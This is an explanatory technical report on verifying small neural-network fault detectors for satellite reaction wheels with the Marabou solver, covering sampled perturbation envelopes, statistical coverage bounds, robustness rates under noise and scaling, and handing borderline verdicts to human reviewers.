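| Generating road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying images, fully connected layers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classifying images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

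A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, and tools solved nearly all of their queries. The networks that classify images in 100 categories are mostly smaller, but every pixel can vary. Their set is also deliberately harder, because its creators removed the queries that a simple bound calculation could prove. In the set on aircraft parts, the robustness queries let at most 16 of the inputs vary.

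Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds without case splits, solved only 92. On the main track as a whole it solved 46%, so case splits and other refinements account for roughly half of what the best tool achieves.

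Some image classifiers of moderate size remain difficult to verify even when trained to be robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. He then selected 60 queries for the 2026 competition, favoring the slow and unsolved ones, and the best tool solved 38.

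The competition networks most similar to the reaction wheel's are a set that classifies sentences. Each has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The set's creators drew their boxes around perturbed copies of each sentence, much as Longuet and colleagues did with histograms. The set has 1,080 queries, each with a 20-second limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsolved across the whole track. At least 91 of those concern image networks, so the tool must have solved at least 89% of the sentence queries.

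Longuet and colleagues chose Marabou because it is complete for small ReLU networks and has a convenient Python interface. Wu and colleagues report that it came second overall in the 2023 competition and first among tools that run without a graphics processor. It was not among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026, when the leading programs combined case splitting with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, but the choice of solver matters little for a network with ten hidden neurons. Longuet and colleagues could probably make the wheel's networks several times larger and still get definite answers, which would be useful if larger networks distinguished D2 from D3 more reliably.

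## Sampling through the data pipeline

A proof from Marabou holds for every histogram in a box, but noise and sensor faults disturb the raw measurements. Extending the guarantee to those measurements requires knowing which histograms a disturbance can produce. Longuet and colleagues estimated these histograms by sampling, so their guarantee for the raw data is weaker than their proof about the network.

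### Why the proof starts at the histogram

An end-to-end proof would require calculating every histogram the pipeline can produce from P_ε(s), the set of perturbed series, and then verifying the network on all of them. Marabou can do only the second step. The pipeline is written in Python, for which Longuet and colleagues know of no formal analysis tool, and its algorithm was not designed with verification in mind.

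The programming language is probably a smaller obstacle than the complicated calculations, which would remain even if engineers rewrote the pipeline in a language that has analysis tools. In particular, the changepoint search makes a yes-or-no decision at each of about 80,000 measurements, and every later step depends on the result.

The lower and upper limits that Marabou takes for each bin also fit the true set of histograms poorly. If a histogram contains 26 jumps, every bin holds a multiple of 1/26, so the histograms that a disturbance can produce are isolated points. A box around them also contains the points in between, which no disturbance can produce.

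### Building the envelope

Longuet and colleagues replaced the missing calculation with the following procedure:

1. Take a series that the detector classifies correctly, and choose a type of disturbance and a strength ε.
2. Apply the disturbance ten times to get ten perturbed copies of the series.
3. Run each copy through the pipeline to get ten histograms.
4. Record the lowest value u_k and the highest value v_k of each bin k. These limits define the envelope.
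5. Use Marabou to check whether the network gives every histogram in the envelope the original class.

For random disturbances, such as Gaussian noise or missing data, each copy uses new random numbers. At low strengths some of the ten histograms may still be similar, because the processing absorbs small differences. A linear trend and a change of scale involve no randomness, so repeating them would give ten identical copies. The researchers therefore vary the strength of these disturbances, for example from 0.5ε to ε for scaling.

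The limits come only from the perturbed copies, so the envelope may not contain the histogram of the original series. Adding that histogram to the other ten would take almost no extra work.

### Two kinds of error

The envelope can leave out histograms that the disturbance can produce. If the network misclassifies one of these, Marabou may still prove the whole envelope robust, even though the detector's answer can change. The envelope can also contain histograms that no perturbed series produces, and a counterexample among these is spurious. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both errors but say their experiments showed the envelope to be a rather good approximation.

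Unreachable histograms can easily outnumber reachable ones in the envelope. Suppose that 25 of 26 jumps always stay in their bins and noise can move the last one into any of 20 bins. Only 20 histograms are possible, and the values in each add up to 1. If the copies include all 20, the envelope lets each of those bins vary by 1/26 independently of the rest. It therefore contains a histogram with every bin at its upper limit, whose values add up to 45/26, or about 1.73.

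Engineers could remove many of these cases, at least for the D histogram, by requiring its relative frequencies to sum to 1. This condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it. To check a particular counterexample, they could look for a perturbed series that produces a similar histogram and the same wrong class. Finding one would confirm that the weakness matters in practice.

Extra copies can only widen the envelope. A wider envelope is less likely to leave out a reachable histogram, but it also includes more unreachable ones, which makes robustness harder to prove. The share of series that the researchers prove robust may therefore be too high or too low, and the method does not show which.

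### What ten copies cover

Longuet and colleagues tried several numbers of copies and chose ten, which they considered a good compromise. Going from 10 to 100 widened the envelope by about 2% but took roughly nine times as much computation.

The average width is not the same as the chance that the next copy falls outside. Suppose that a bin's values in the perturbed copies are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Among n + 1 such values, each is equally likely to be the largest. The newest one therefore has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being above all the others and the same chance of being below them:

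P(next value falls outside the range of n copies) = 2/(n + 1)

For a whole histogram, the chance that at least one bin leaves its range is at most the sum of the chances for all bins. This is called a union bound. With 20 bins, chosen for illustration, it gives:

| Copies | Chance of leaving the range, one bin | Upper bound for 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | None (the sum exceeds 100%) |
| 100 | 2% | 40% |
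| 800 | 0.25% | 5% |

If the verified networks have about 36 bins, as the size of the Marabou queries suggests, a bound of 5% needs about 1,440 copies.

The union bound can be far from the true figure. With ten copies and 20 bins, about 98% of new histograms would fall outside the envelope if the bins were independent, but only 18% would if they all rose and fell together. Real bins also take a limited number of values, and many may be empty in every copy, so a new value can equal an old one. Such ties stay within the range, which makes 2/(n + 1) an upper limit for these bins.

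Leaving the envelope does not necessarily change the class either, because the region in which the network gives the same answer usually extends beyond the box, sometimes by a wide margin. The arithmetic bounds the proof's coverage and does not estimate the detector's failure rate.

The reported 2% growth in the envelope between 10 and 100 copies suggests that the bins vary in steps. The expected range would grow by 63% if a bin's values followed a Gaussian distribution, and by 20% even if they were uniform. A jump near the edge of a bin, which lands on one side in some copies and on the other side in the rest, fits the figure much better. If a bin had two possible values and the rarer one appeared in a third of the copies, ten copies would include both about 98% of the time, so another 90 would widen the envelope by about 2% on average.

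However, an average widening of 2% could mean that every envelope grows slightly, or that one in fifty doubles in width. If an error affects one copy in a hundred, there is a 90% chance that none of ten copies will contain it. Longuet and colleagues also give a single figure for all disturbances. If that figure includes linear trends and changes of scale, they would lower the average, because 100 strengths in the same range would give nearly the same envelope as ten.

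The extra computation would be practical for a final check. In the companion paper, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues report that their version of the detector takes about a tenth of a second per series on a laptop. For a study of 2,000 series, six disturbances and ten strengths, running ten copies of each combination would take about 33 hours on one processor, and 100 copies would take about two weeks. The runs are independent, so 20 processors would cut the two weeks to less than a day.

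### Noise without an upper limit

Local robustness requires the same class for every series in P_ε(s). But Gaussian noise can take any value, however improbable, so P_ε(s) contains every possible series, including those of wheels with other faults. Only a detector that always gave the same answer could satisfy the property. Poisson noise is never negative, but it has no upper limit and causes much the same problem. For both, the claim has to become probabilistic:

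P(Class(x) = Class(s)) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a randomly perturbed copy of s and δ is a small tolerated chance of a change.

One way to get such a claim is to prove robustness for all noise up to a cut-off and state the probability that the noise exceeds it. Gaussian noise exceeds six standard deviations about twice in a billion draws. With the cut-off there, a run of 80,000 spin rates and 80,000 friction values has about a 0.03% chance of exceeding it at least once, so δ could be 0.03%.

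The proof would be hard to obtain, because a set of bounded disturbances includes patterns that random noise essentially never produces. Suppose noise can move each friction measurement by up to r in either direction. The set includes a series with +r throughout the first half and −r throughout the second. If the wheel keeps turning the same way, this series is indistinguishable from a drop of 2r in dry friction. The set also includes series with several such false jumps.

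The uniform noise that Longuet and colleagues tested is bounded, so the original property makes sense for it, but such patterns may still make the property false. The chance that 80,000 independent noise values are positive in the first half and negative in the second is 1 in 2^80,000, so no feasible number of random copies would reveal the problem. For random noise, the probabilistic claim is also closer to what an operator needs. Proofs about every disturbance in a set are more useful for faults with a pattern, such as a drifting sensor.

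### When the changepoint search fails

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues call their algorithm "inherently fragile" because a single error in the changepoint search, such as a missed changepoint, can invalidate the whole sequence in which it attributes jumps to processes in the bearing. The verified detector does not attribute jumps to processes, but it has to match rises with falls to recognise anomaly C, and a missed changepoint disrupts this matching too.

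In the earlier example, dry friction of 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 over five intervals gave a C entry at 0.5 and D entries at 0.2 and 0.4. If the search misses the fall from 1.5 to 1.0, the software treats the second and third intervals as one and estimates their friction at about 1.25, assuming they are equally long. The jumps become +0.25, −0.05 and +0.4. None form a pair, so the C histogram is empty and the D histogram has three entries, of which only 0.4 is correct.

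Even noise of 0.5% can change a histogram bin by many times that amount if it pushes one jump across a bin edge. In a histogram of 26 jumps, moving one jump shifts about 4% of the total weight from one bin to another. If the verified detector puts only 13 of those jumps into the D histogram, each accounts for almost 8%.

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues tuned their search on artificial data to miss 0.1% of jumps three times as large as the noise. If this rate applied to all 26 jumps in a run, the search would miss at least one in about 2.6% of runs. Ten perturbed copies would have a 23% chance of including such a miss. If none of them included one, the envelope would not cover the effects of a missed jump.

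Smaller jumps are harder to find. In 2024, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues tested an earlier search on 200 simulated runs, each with a single rise in dry friction of 0.3 or 0.5 times the noise level. The search detected no change in 4.5% of the runs.

False changepoints are easier to repair than missed ones. The companion algorithm can discard a changepoint if the friction before and after it is similar, and in about 38% of runs it discarded at least one. It cannot restore a changepoint that the search missed. Longuet and colleagues describe no discarding step in the verified detector, where a false changepoint would usually add a jump of almost zero to a histogram.

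Engineers could check the network against such errors without simulating any noise. If a histogram has 26 jumps and 36 bins, moving one jump to another bin can produce at most 26 × 35 = 910 new histograms, and moving two can produce about 400,000. A network with ten hidden neurons can classify all of them in seconds, which would show which misplaced jumps change the class. A missed changepoint can alter more entries, as in the example above, but engineers could generate those cases by merging each pair of neighbouring intervals.

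### Bounds from sampling

Control engineers have a similar problem when they want to know which states a system can reach, and they have worked out what a given number of samples can guarantee. *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (Devonport and Arcak, 2019) describes a procedure nearly the same as the envelope method. The procedure draws random starting states and inputs, simulates the result of each, and takes the smallest box that contains all the results. It works even if the inside of the system is unknown, so it could handle complicated Python code.

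The guarantee limits the violation probability, which is the chance that a new sample falls outside the set. It has the form

P(violation probability > ε) ≤ β

In this formula, ε is the tolerated share of outcomes outside the box, not the strength of a disturbance, and β is the chance that the samples produce a box that misses more than that share. The 2/(n + 1) rule is an average over all the boxes that sampling might produce, whereas this guarantee applies to the particular box that engineers have built.

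The scenario approach is one way to estimate a set that contains most possible outcomes. It replaces the infinitely many conditions needed to contain every outcome with a finite sample of them. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) mentions boxes and ellipsoids among the shapes that researchers have estimated this way. A box over 20 bins has 40 sides, each touching one extreme sample, so at most 40 samples determine it. The standard scenario bound then requires roughly 1,000 copies for 95% confidence that at most 5% of outcomes lie outside the box. Ten copies are too few for a useful bound.

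Engineers can also test the box on fresh samples, which is called the holdout method. If they generate 300 new perturbed copies after building the box and none fall outside it, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such copies would. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares the holdout method with scenario optimization and conformal prediction, which also uses held-out samples.

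Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, tried the method on simulations of an oscillator with two state variables and a quadrotor drone with six. They had 3,000 samples for each system, used some to build the set and tested it on the rest. With β at one in a billion, they obtained these limits on the share of outcomes outside the set:

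| Samples used to build the set | Oscillator | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The limits in the first row are high because the sets missed most outcomes. The test used 2,990 fresh samples, so its size does not explain them. The researchers fitted curved shapes closely around the samples. A box leaves more room around them, so the percentages do not carry over to the reaction wheel, but they show how poorly ten samples can represent a system with only two variables.

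The holdout method also performed better than a scenario bound calculated from all 3,000 samples. For the quadrotor, the scenario calculation took about 5.5 hours and gave a limit of 5.1%, while the holdout method took less than a minute and gave 1.9% at best.

Since the claim about noise has to be probabilistic, engineers could do without the envelope. They could make 300 randomly perturbed copies of a series, run the complete detector on each and count how often the class changes. If it never changes, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a change is below 1%. This test also covers the thresholds and the order of the modules, which the proofs leave out.

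Marabou cannot improve on this result for the kind of noise in the sample. Once it has proved the envelope robust, the network's answer can change only if the histogram leaves the envelope. But a histogram can leave without changing the class, so counting departures gives a limit no better than counting class changes. The proof is more useful for disturbances that nobody has sampled, because the network gives the same answer for any histogram inside the envelope, even if a different kind of noise or an unexpected fault produced it.

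Sampling alone cannot provide certainty. Dietrich and colleagues argue that turning a probabilistic bound into an absolute one requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, plus an extra assumption, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The reaction wheel's pipeline has no such limit, because an arbitrarily small change in friction can move a jump into the next bin.

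### Proofs that include the pipeline

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single values. Each step follows rules that ensure the result contains every possible output, so the final set includes every reachable histogram, though it may also include unreachable ones. A proof that covers the whole set would therefore hold for the raw measurements.

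A simplified detector shows how this could work. Suppose the changepoints are fixed, viscous friction has been subtracted, and each jump is the difference between the average friction in two neighbouring intervals. If noise moves every measurement by at most r, each average moves by at most r and each jump by at most 2r. A jump of 0.5 in a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore stays in its bin as long as r is below 0.05. If every jump in the run stays in its bin, the histogram and the class cannot change. This proof covers every step from the measurements to the class and does not require a solver.

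With r = 0.06, the jump can be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, which puts it in one of three bins, so engineers would have to check three histograms. If five jumps could each land in two bins, there would be 32 histograms, still few enough to check one by one. For larger numbers of histograms, engineers could give Marabou a box guaranteed to contain them all.

The changepoint search is the hard part, but it can be bounded too. Suppose the software records a changepoint when the root mean square error of the fit exceeds 0.10. If no friction value moves by more than 0.02, the old coefficients fit the new data with an error at most 0.02 larger, and the same holds with old and new swapped. The error of the best fit therefore changes by at most 0.02, so the result can change only for windows with an error between 0.08 and 0.12. Noise in the spin rate would widen this range.

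Some windows will always be undecided, because the error rises gradually through the band as the window moves onto a real jump. This makes the exact position of the changepoint uncertain. Treating every combination of positions as a separate case would soon become impractical, as it does with undecided ReLUs. It would be better to treat the position as an interval and ignore the measurements near it when estimating friction. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues already leave out such measurements, though they do so because noise can make the search place a changepoint slightly too early or too late.

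A change of scale is easier to analyse than noise. If the spin rate and the friction both grow by 3%, the friction equation still holds with the same viscous coefficient and 3% more dry friction, and every jump also grows by 3%. Engineers can therefore calculate the exact strength at which each jump crosses into the next bin. For example, a jump of 0.48 crosses an edge at 0.5 when the scale increases by 4.2%. As long as the changepoints stay the same, the histogram changes only at these strengths, so checking one histogram in each interval between them would cover the whole range. The ten sampled strengths could miss a short interval.

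Engineers could also redesign the histogram to make it less sensitive to small changes in a jump. At present, jumps of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different bins if there is an edge at 0.5. Engineers could instead split each jump's weight linearly between the two bins with the nearest centres, giving more to the closer one. With centres at 0.4 and 0.6, the upper bin would get 45% of the weight of a 0.49 jump and 55% of the weight of a 0.51 jump. In a histogram of 26 jumps, changing one jump from 0.49 to 0.51 would move about 0.4% of the total weight instead of 4%. The rule is piecewise linear, so engineers could add it to the network's constraints and use Marabou to verify both together.

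The networks would have to be retrained on such histograms, and the detector might become less accurate, since the sharp bins may help it distinguish urgency levels. The new histogram would also not correct a missed changepoint. Longuet and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards an end-to-end methodology. For this detector, the next step would be a changepoint search whose errors engineers can bound.

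## Robustness under perturbation and near decision boundaries

Longuet and colleagues tested how much disturbance the two networks tolerate. They altered correctly classified series in six ways, built an envelope for each series at each strength, and used Marabou to determine whether the network assigns the original class to everything in the envelope. The networks tolerated some disturbances well and others badly. A fault detector has to change its output when the wheel gets worse, so a perfect score should not be the goal.

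### Six ways to disturb a series

The researchers chose the perturbations with domain experts:

- Gaussian noise adds a random value with mean 0 and variance 1 to each measurement, multiplied by ε and by the amplitude of the signal. At ε = 0.01, the typical error is 1% of the amplitude.
- Uniform noise works the same way, but its values lie between −1 and 1 before scaling.
- Poisson noise uses whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) that average 1, so it always pushes the signal upwards.
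- A linear trend adds a bias that grows at the constant rate ε, as a degrading sensor might.
- Missing data means that a randomly chosen share ε of the measurements disappears, for example because of communication problems.
- Amplitude scaling changes the whole series by the same percentage.

The same ε means something different for each type, so the researchers compared them by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. For an original series s with n measurements and a perturbed version p, it is

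SNR(s, p) = 10 log₁₀( Power(s) / Power(s − p) ), where Power(s) = (1/n) Σ s_k²

A higher SNR means a weaker disturbance, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. For scaling, the difference between the two series is ε times the original, so the SNR is −20 log₁₀ ε. A 10% change gives an SNR of 20 dB, a 2% change gives 34 dB and a 1% change gives 40 dB.

The comparison by SNR matters for the random noises because comparing them by ε alone would favour uniform noise. At the same ε, uniform noise has a third of the power of Gaussian noise, and Poisson noise has twice as much as Gaussian noise.

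Longuet and colleagues started at ε = 0.001 and increased the perturbation strength in logarithmic steps until the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) fell to 20 dB for scaling and 35 dB for the other types. They report that the classifier always lost its robustness beyond those limits. SNR is undefined for missing data because there is no value to subtract, so they removed between 0.1% and 50% of the measurements instead.

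At 35 dB, the root mean square of the disturbance is only 1.8% of the signal's, but that is still large for this detector, which depends on small jumps in friction. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues found that about one friction measurement in 1,000 deviates from the fitted equation by more than 0.08, on a scale where the lowest friction is about 1. If the noise is Gaussian, its standard deviation is about 0.024. For a wheel with a typical friction of 2, a 35 dB disturbance is about 0.036, or one and a half times the existing noise.

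### What the robustness rate counts

For a class X, a perturbation t and a strength ε, the robustness rate is

R(X, t, ε) = N_lr(X, t, ε) / N_c(X)

N_c(X) is the number of correctly classified series of class X in the experiment, and N_lr(X, t, ε) is the number of those for which Marabou proved that the entire envelope is in the same class.

The experiment covered all three urgency levels of anomalies C and D, plus 300 series each for "no C" and "no D". The "no C" sample has 50 series from each of the six classes that reach the C network without having anomaly C: nominal, A1, A2, D1, D2 and D3. The "no D" sample has 100 each of nominal, A1 and A2. Only the 50 nominal series in the "no C" sample come from healthy wheels. A rate measured on 50 series can be off by as much as 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the experiment shows little about how often noise would make the C network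 raise a false alarm on a healthy wheel.

The robustness rate excludes misclassified series, so it overstates how well the detector performs on classes where it makes more mistakes. The share of all series that are both correctly classified and robust is the robustness rate times the accuracy. The detector classified 79.7% of D2 series correctly, so that share could not exceed 79.7% for D2 even if every correct classification were robust.

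In another respect, the rate is strict because one counterexample anywhere in the envelope fails a series, however improbable that histogram is. Probabilistic certificates are less strict because they ignore very unlikely disturbances. Slides by ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, mention one such method whose certificates are around 1.8 and 3.5 times as large as worst-case ones, with at least 99.99% confidence. A low robustness rate under noise therefore means that Marabou could find a failure for most series, but the network may still classify most noisy copies correctly.

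### Results for each perturbation

Among the random noises, both networks were much more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian or Poisson noise at similar SNRs, and least robust to Poisson noise. Longuet and colleagues do not explain this order. The changepoint search may be part of the reason, since it looks for windows where the friction equation fits badly. Uniform noise has no extreme values, so at equal power the mean squared error in a window varies about 37% less than with Gaussian noise, and the search is less likely to flag noise as a jump.

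Poisson noise has more extreme values than either. About 1.9% of its values lie at least three standard deviations above its mean, compared with 0.13% for Gaussian noise. Half of its power is a constant offset, which should cancel when the software subtracts the friction in one interval from that in the next, as long as the wheel keeps turning the same way. If the wheel reverses, dry friction changes sign but the offset does not, so friction seems too high in one direction and too low in the other. The software would then record a false jump of twice the offset.

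Strong noise will eventually defeat any search with a fixed threshold. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues describe how to set the threshold in their version from the noise variance, so that noise alone has, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding it. In the example above, a 35 dB disturbance increases the standard deviation of the total noise by about 80%. If the threshold stayed the same, that chance would rise to roughly 1 in 1,500 for each measurement, and a run has 80,000 measurements. A threshold that followed the measured noise would avoid most of these false changepoints but miss more small jumps.

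A linear trend did little harm at similar SNRs, probably because the histograms contain only differences between neighbouring intervals. A run with 26 changepoints has 27 intervals, so a drift over the whole run changes each jump by only about 1/27 of the total drift. With a friction of 2, a trend at 35 dB reaches about 0.06 by the end of the run and shifts each jump by about 0.002.

The same trend raises the mean dry friction by about 0.03, and the choice between A1, A2 and nominal depends on this mean. The robustness rate covers only the networks, so it would not reflect a healthy wheel whose mean friction drifts over the A1 threshold.

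Losing even half of the measurements also caused no radical change for most classes. An average interval has about 3,000 measurements, and losing half at random makes the friction estimate only about 40% less precise. Short intervals are more vulnerable. In one illustrative model by Penacho Riveiros and colleagues, an oil pocket raises friction for at most 200 measurements. If such a rise lasted for 60 measurements, losing half would leave about 30, possibly fewer than the search needs.

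The result for random loss of 50% of measurements does not cover the loss of a continuous stretch, which an interrupted connection would probably cause. Losing 5% of a run in one block would delete 4,000 consecutive measurements, which could include both the rise and the fall that characterise anomaly C.

Scaling changes of more than 2% strongly affected the class in both networks, probably because scaling pushes jumps across bin edges. If the bins are 0.05 wide and the jumps are around 0.5, a 2% increase moves each jump by about 0.01, so about one in five crosses an edge. A 10% increase moves all of them into the next bin. Noise moves some jumps up and others down, but scaling moves them all in the same direction, as a more urgent anomaly would.

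A 2% error could easily arise in practice. The friction estimate depends on a constant that converts motor current into torque, and at a steady speed a 2% error in that constant changes the estimate by 2%. A similar error arises if the simulator's friction differs from the real wheel's by a few percent. Engineers deploying the detector would need to calibrate the constant for each wheel, or divide each run's friction by a reference value measured while that wheel was healthy.

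### Detection without the urgency level

Longuet and colleagues then repeated the count with only two classes per network, anomaly present or absent. For a C1 series, a change to C2 or C3 no longer counts as a failure, but a change to "no C" still does. The criterion for a "no C" series stays the same, because a change to any of the three C levels would be a false alarm.

The results improved throughout, as expected under a weaker requirement. The improvement was largest for scaling, where the networks often changed an anomaly's level but were quite robust in detecting it. Linear trends and missing data again had little effect.

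Both Gaussian and Poisson noise made missed anomalies more likely, and under strong Poisson noise the networks could miss up to 100% of them. At 100%, the envelope for every anomalous series contained at least one histogram that the network would classify as healthy, but the detector would not necessarily miss every fault in noisy data.

When scaling caused a detection error, the networks were more likely to miss an anomaly than to raise a false alarm. This is odd if the scaling is upwards, because larger jumps should make an anomaly look worse. The shape of the envelope may explain it. When a jump moves from one bin to the next, the first bin is low in some copies and the second is low in others. The envelope therefore includes a histogram in which both are low, as if the jump had vanished. No change of scale can produce that histogram, and the network may well classify it as "no C". The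 same effect could inflate the figures for noise. Repeating the queries with the histogram's total weight fixed, as suggested earlier, would test this.

A wrong "no C" also does not necessarily prevent an alarm, because a later module may still report an anomaly, though of the wrong type. Engineers would have to run the complete detector on the perturbed series to find out how often the operator would receive no alarm.

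### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

According to the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guarantees from tools such as Marabou apply only to small regions around individual points. No number of these regions can cover every possible input, because any classifier with at least two classes has a decision boundary, and robustness fails there.

If ε is the same everywhere, a classifier that labels one input a nominal and another input b C3 can't be robust at every input. We can walk from a to b in steps smaller than ε. If the classifier were robust at every input, no step could change the class, so it would label b nominal instead of C3.

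Even if the tolerance can differ from point to point, the classifier cannot be robust at every input. On the straight line from a to b, the first unbroken stretch of nominal inputs ends at some point q. Every neighbourhood of q contains both nominal inputs and inputs of another class, so the classifier is not robust at q for any positive tolerance. The argument requires only a continuous path between the two inputs, so on any connected input space, only a classifier that assigns every input the same class can be robust everywhere.

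The raw series form such a space. Gradually blending a healthy series into one from a C3 wheel must change the detector's answer at some point. If the two series differ by at most 30% of the amplitude at any measurement, 61 equal steps can turn one into the other, with each step changing every measurement by less than 0.5% of the amplitude. At least one of those steps changes the answer.

The histograms are an exception because those with a fixed number of jumps are isolated points. If moving one jump is the smallest possible change, a network could in theory keep its class under any smaller perturbation at every histogram that can occur. The proof would be trivial, though, because no perturbation that small could turn one histogram into another.

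### How far away the boundary is

The scores show how close a particular input is to the boundary. Let g be the gap between the highest score and the score of another class. The class changes only when g falls to zero. If g can change by at most L for each unit of distance, the input has to move at least g/L before that happens:

distance to the boundary ≥ g / L

L is called the Lipschitz constant of the gap. With several competing classes, the smallest value of g/L counts.

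In the toy network solved by hand earlier, the scores at (0.6, 0.3) are 0.3 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.2. With the two ReLUs combined, the gap is always h1 − h2 − 0.1. If each input can move by up to r, the gap can shrink by up to 2r, so L = 2 and the distance to the decision boundary is at least 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The first counterexample appeared at exactly this perturbation size.

The best value of L is harder to find for larger networks. A simple upper limit comes from multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network and adding the results. In the toy network this gives L = 4, because the sum includes both hidden neurons although only one is active at a time. The guaranteed distance is then 0.05, which is valid but half the true distance. The error usually grows with the number of neurons. Marabou can find the exact distance by testing boxes of different sizes.

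A satellite could calculate the simple bound for every verdict. Engineers on the ground would work out L for each pair of classes, and the on-board software would need only three subtractions and three divisions. In a histogram of 26 jumps, one misplaced jump changes two bins by about 0.038 each, so a guaranteed distance of 0.04 per bin would show that no single misplaced jump can change the class.

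Training can increase this distance, but only if it reduces L relative to the gap. Halving all the scores halves both L and the gap without moving the boundary.

### When the class ought to change

The network's verdict should be robust to disturbances unrelated to the wheel's condition. Lost measurements do not make a bearing worse, so ideally they would not change the verdict as long as enough data remains.

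Scaling is different, because a real fault can look the same. If a wheel turned 2% faster and its dry friction and jumps had grown by 2%, it would produce the same series as a 2% measurement error, apart from the noise. A classifier that uses only these two series therefore cannot ignore the error and still react to the growth.

Even a perfect detector would therefore fail some robustness tests. Suppose the jumps in anomaly C are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6, and the true urgency level changes at 0.4 and at 0.5. If the jumps can be scaled by up to 2% up or down, about 12% of the wheels are close enough to a boundary that their level should change, and with scaling of up to 10%, about 61% are. A perfect detector would have robustness rates of about 88% and 39%, and a detector with a higher rate would be ignoring real differences.

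The borders between the levels are confidential, so nobody outside the project can calculate the best possible rate for this detector. It may be close to 100% if the simulator produces few cases between the three levels. The near-perfect accuracy for anomaly C suggests that this may be so, in which case the sensitivity to 2% scaling would be a real weakness. For D2 and D3, which the detector often confuses, many series are probably near a border, so low robustness there is less surprising.

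Longuet and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations using data they already have. If most counterexamples occur around series close to the true boundary, the network is behaving correctly. If they also occur around typical C2 series, the network's boundary is in the wrong place or the bins are too sharp.

### Merging levels

Engineers can remove a boundary by merging the classes on either side of it. According to the confusion matrix, if the detector reported D2 and D3 as one level, it would grade 98.9% of D2 series and 100% of D3 series correctly, up from 79.7% and 85.6%. But the operator would lose the distinction between a wheel that may fail and one that is likely to fail soon, which matters for deciding how quickly to act.

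A compromise is to keep all three levels but tolerate a change to the next one. A C1 series would pass if its envelope contained C2 but fail if it contained C3 or "no C". This requires no extra computation, since Marabou already checks each wrong class separately. It would also serve the operator better than either of the published counts, because confusing C1 with C3 could delay a response, and the "anomaly present" count treats that confusion as correct.

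Merging cannot remove the boundary between the mildest anomaly and a healthy wheel, where the detector misses faults or raises false alarms. A continuous measure of severity would avoid a sudden change there. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) illustrates stability for networks that output numbers with an example in which the output must stay between a lower and an upper limit when the input varies by 5%. A network can meet this requirement everywhere and still respond to a growing fault, as long as its output changes gradually. The operator would still need a threshold for acting, but could see that a wheel at 0.49 is almost the same as one at 0.51.

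### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

The detector could also answer "uncertain" near a boundary, giving a definite answer only if the network assigns the same class to every input within ε of the one it received. Two inputs less than ε apart then cannot receive different definite answers. If the detector reports C1 for the first, the network also classifies the second as C1, so the detector reports either C1 or "uncertain" for it. A disturbance smaller than ε can still change the output, but not from a definite alarm to a definite all-clear.

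Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose a statistical version of this idea for aircraft systems. Their method checks individual outputs while the network is in use. It creates random variations of the input, runs the network on each, and counts how many get the same class as the original. If the count is above a threshold, the method accepts the output; otherwise it flags the output for a human expert. A second version uses two thresholds and marks only the cases between them as "unknown".

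The method is meant to catch adversarial inputs, which have tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. It relies on correct answers usually being stable under small changes, while wrong answers of this kind occur in small regions surrounded by inputs with other answers. To choose the size of the variations and the threshold for each class, Katz and colleagues collected correctly classified inputs, created adversarial versions of them, and tried every combination of settings to see which best separated the two groups. They weighted adversarial inputs at 70% because accepting a wrong answer is worse than checking a correct one.

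They tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet and VGG16, with 1,000 variations of each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They compared DEM with LID, an older method that uses the activity of the network's neurons. The ranges below cover all ten categories and both networks.

| Method | Correct outputs accepted | Adversarial inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
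| DEM | 50% to 99% | 86% to 99% |
| LID | 74% to 92% | 30% to 57% |

DEM caught far more adversarial inputs than LID in every category, but it often triggered more unnecessary checks. Katz and colleagues call LID's advantage on correct outputs slight, but for cats on VGG16, LID accepted 85% of them and DEM only 50%. They concede that the overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. In the version with two thresholds, 80% to 91% of the accepted outputs were genuine, but many adversarial inputs were still accepted.

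These figures do not carry over directly to the reaction wheel, where nobody designs inputs to deceive the network and borderline cases come from noise, calibration errors and early-stage faults. Engineers would have to calibrate the method on such cases, and the best test would be whether it flags the D2 and D3 series that the detector confuses.

The workload would also have to be much lower. The four-wheel satellite in the earlier example produces 24 verdicts a day. If the detector flagged half of the correct ones, as DEM did for cats, ground staff would have to check about 12 a day. Flagging a verdict only when a small change would switch it between "anomaly" and "no anomaly" would reduce that number.

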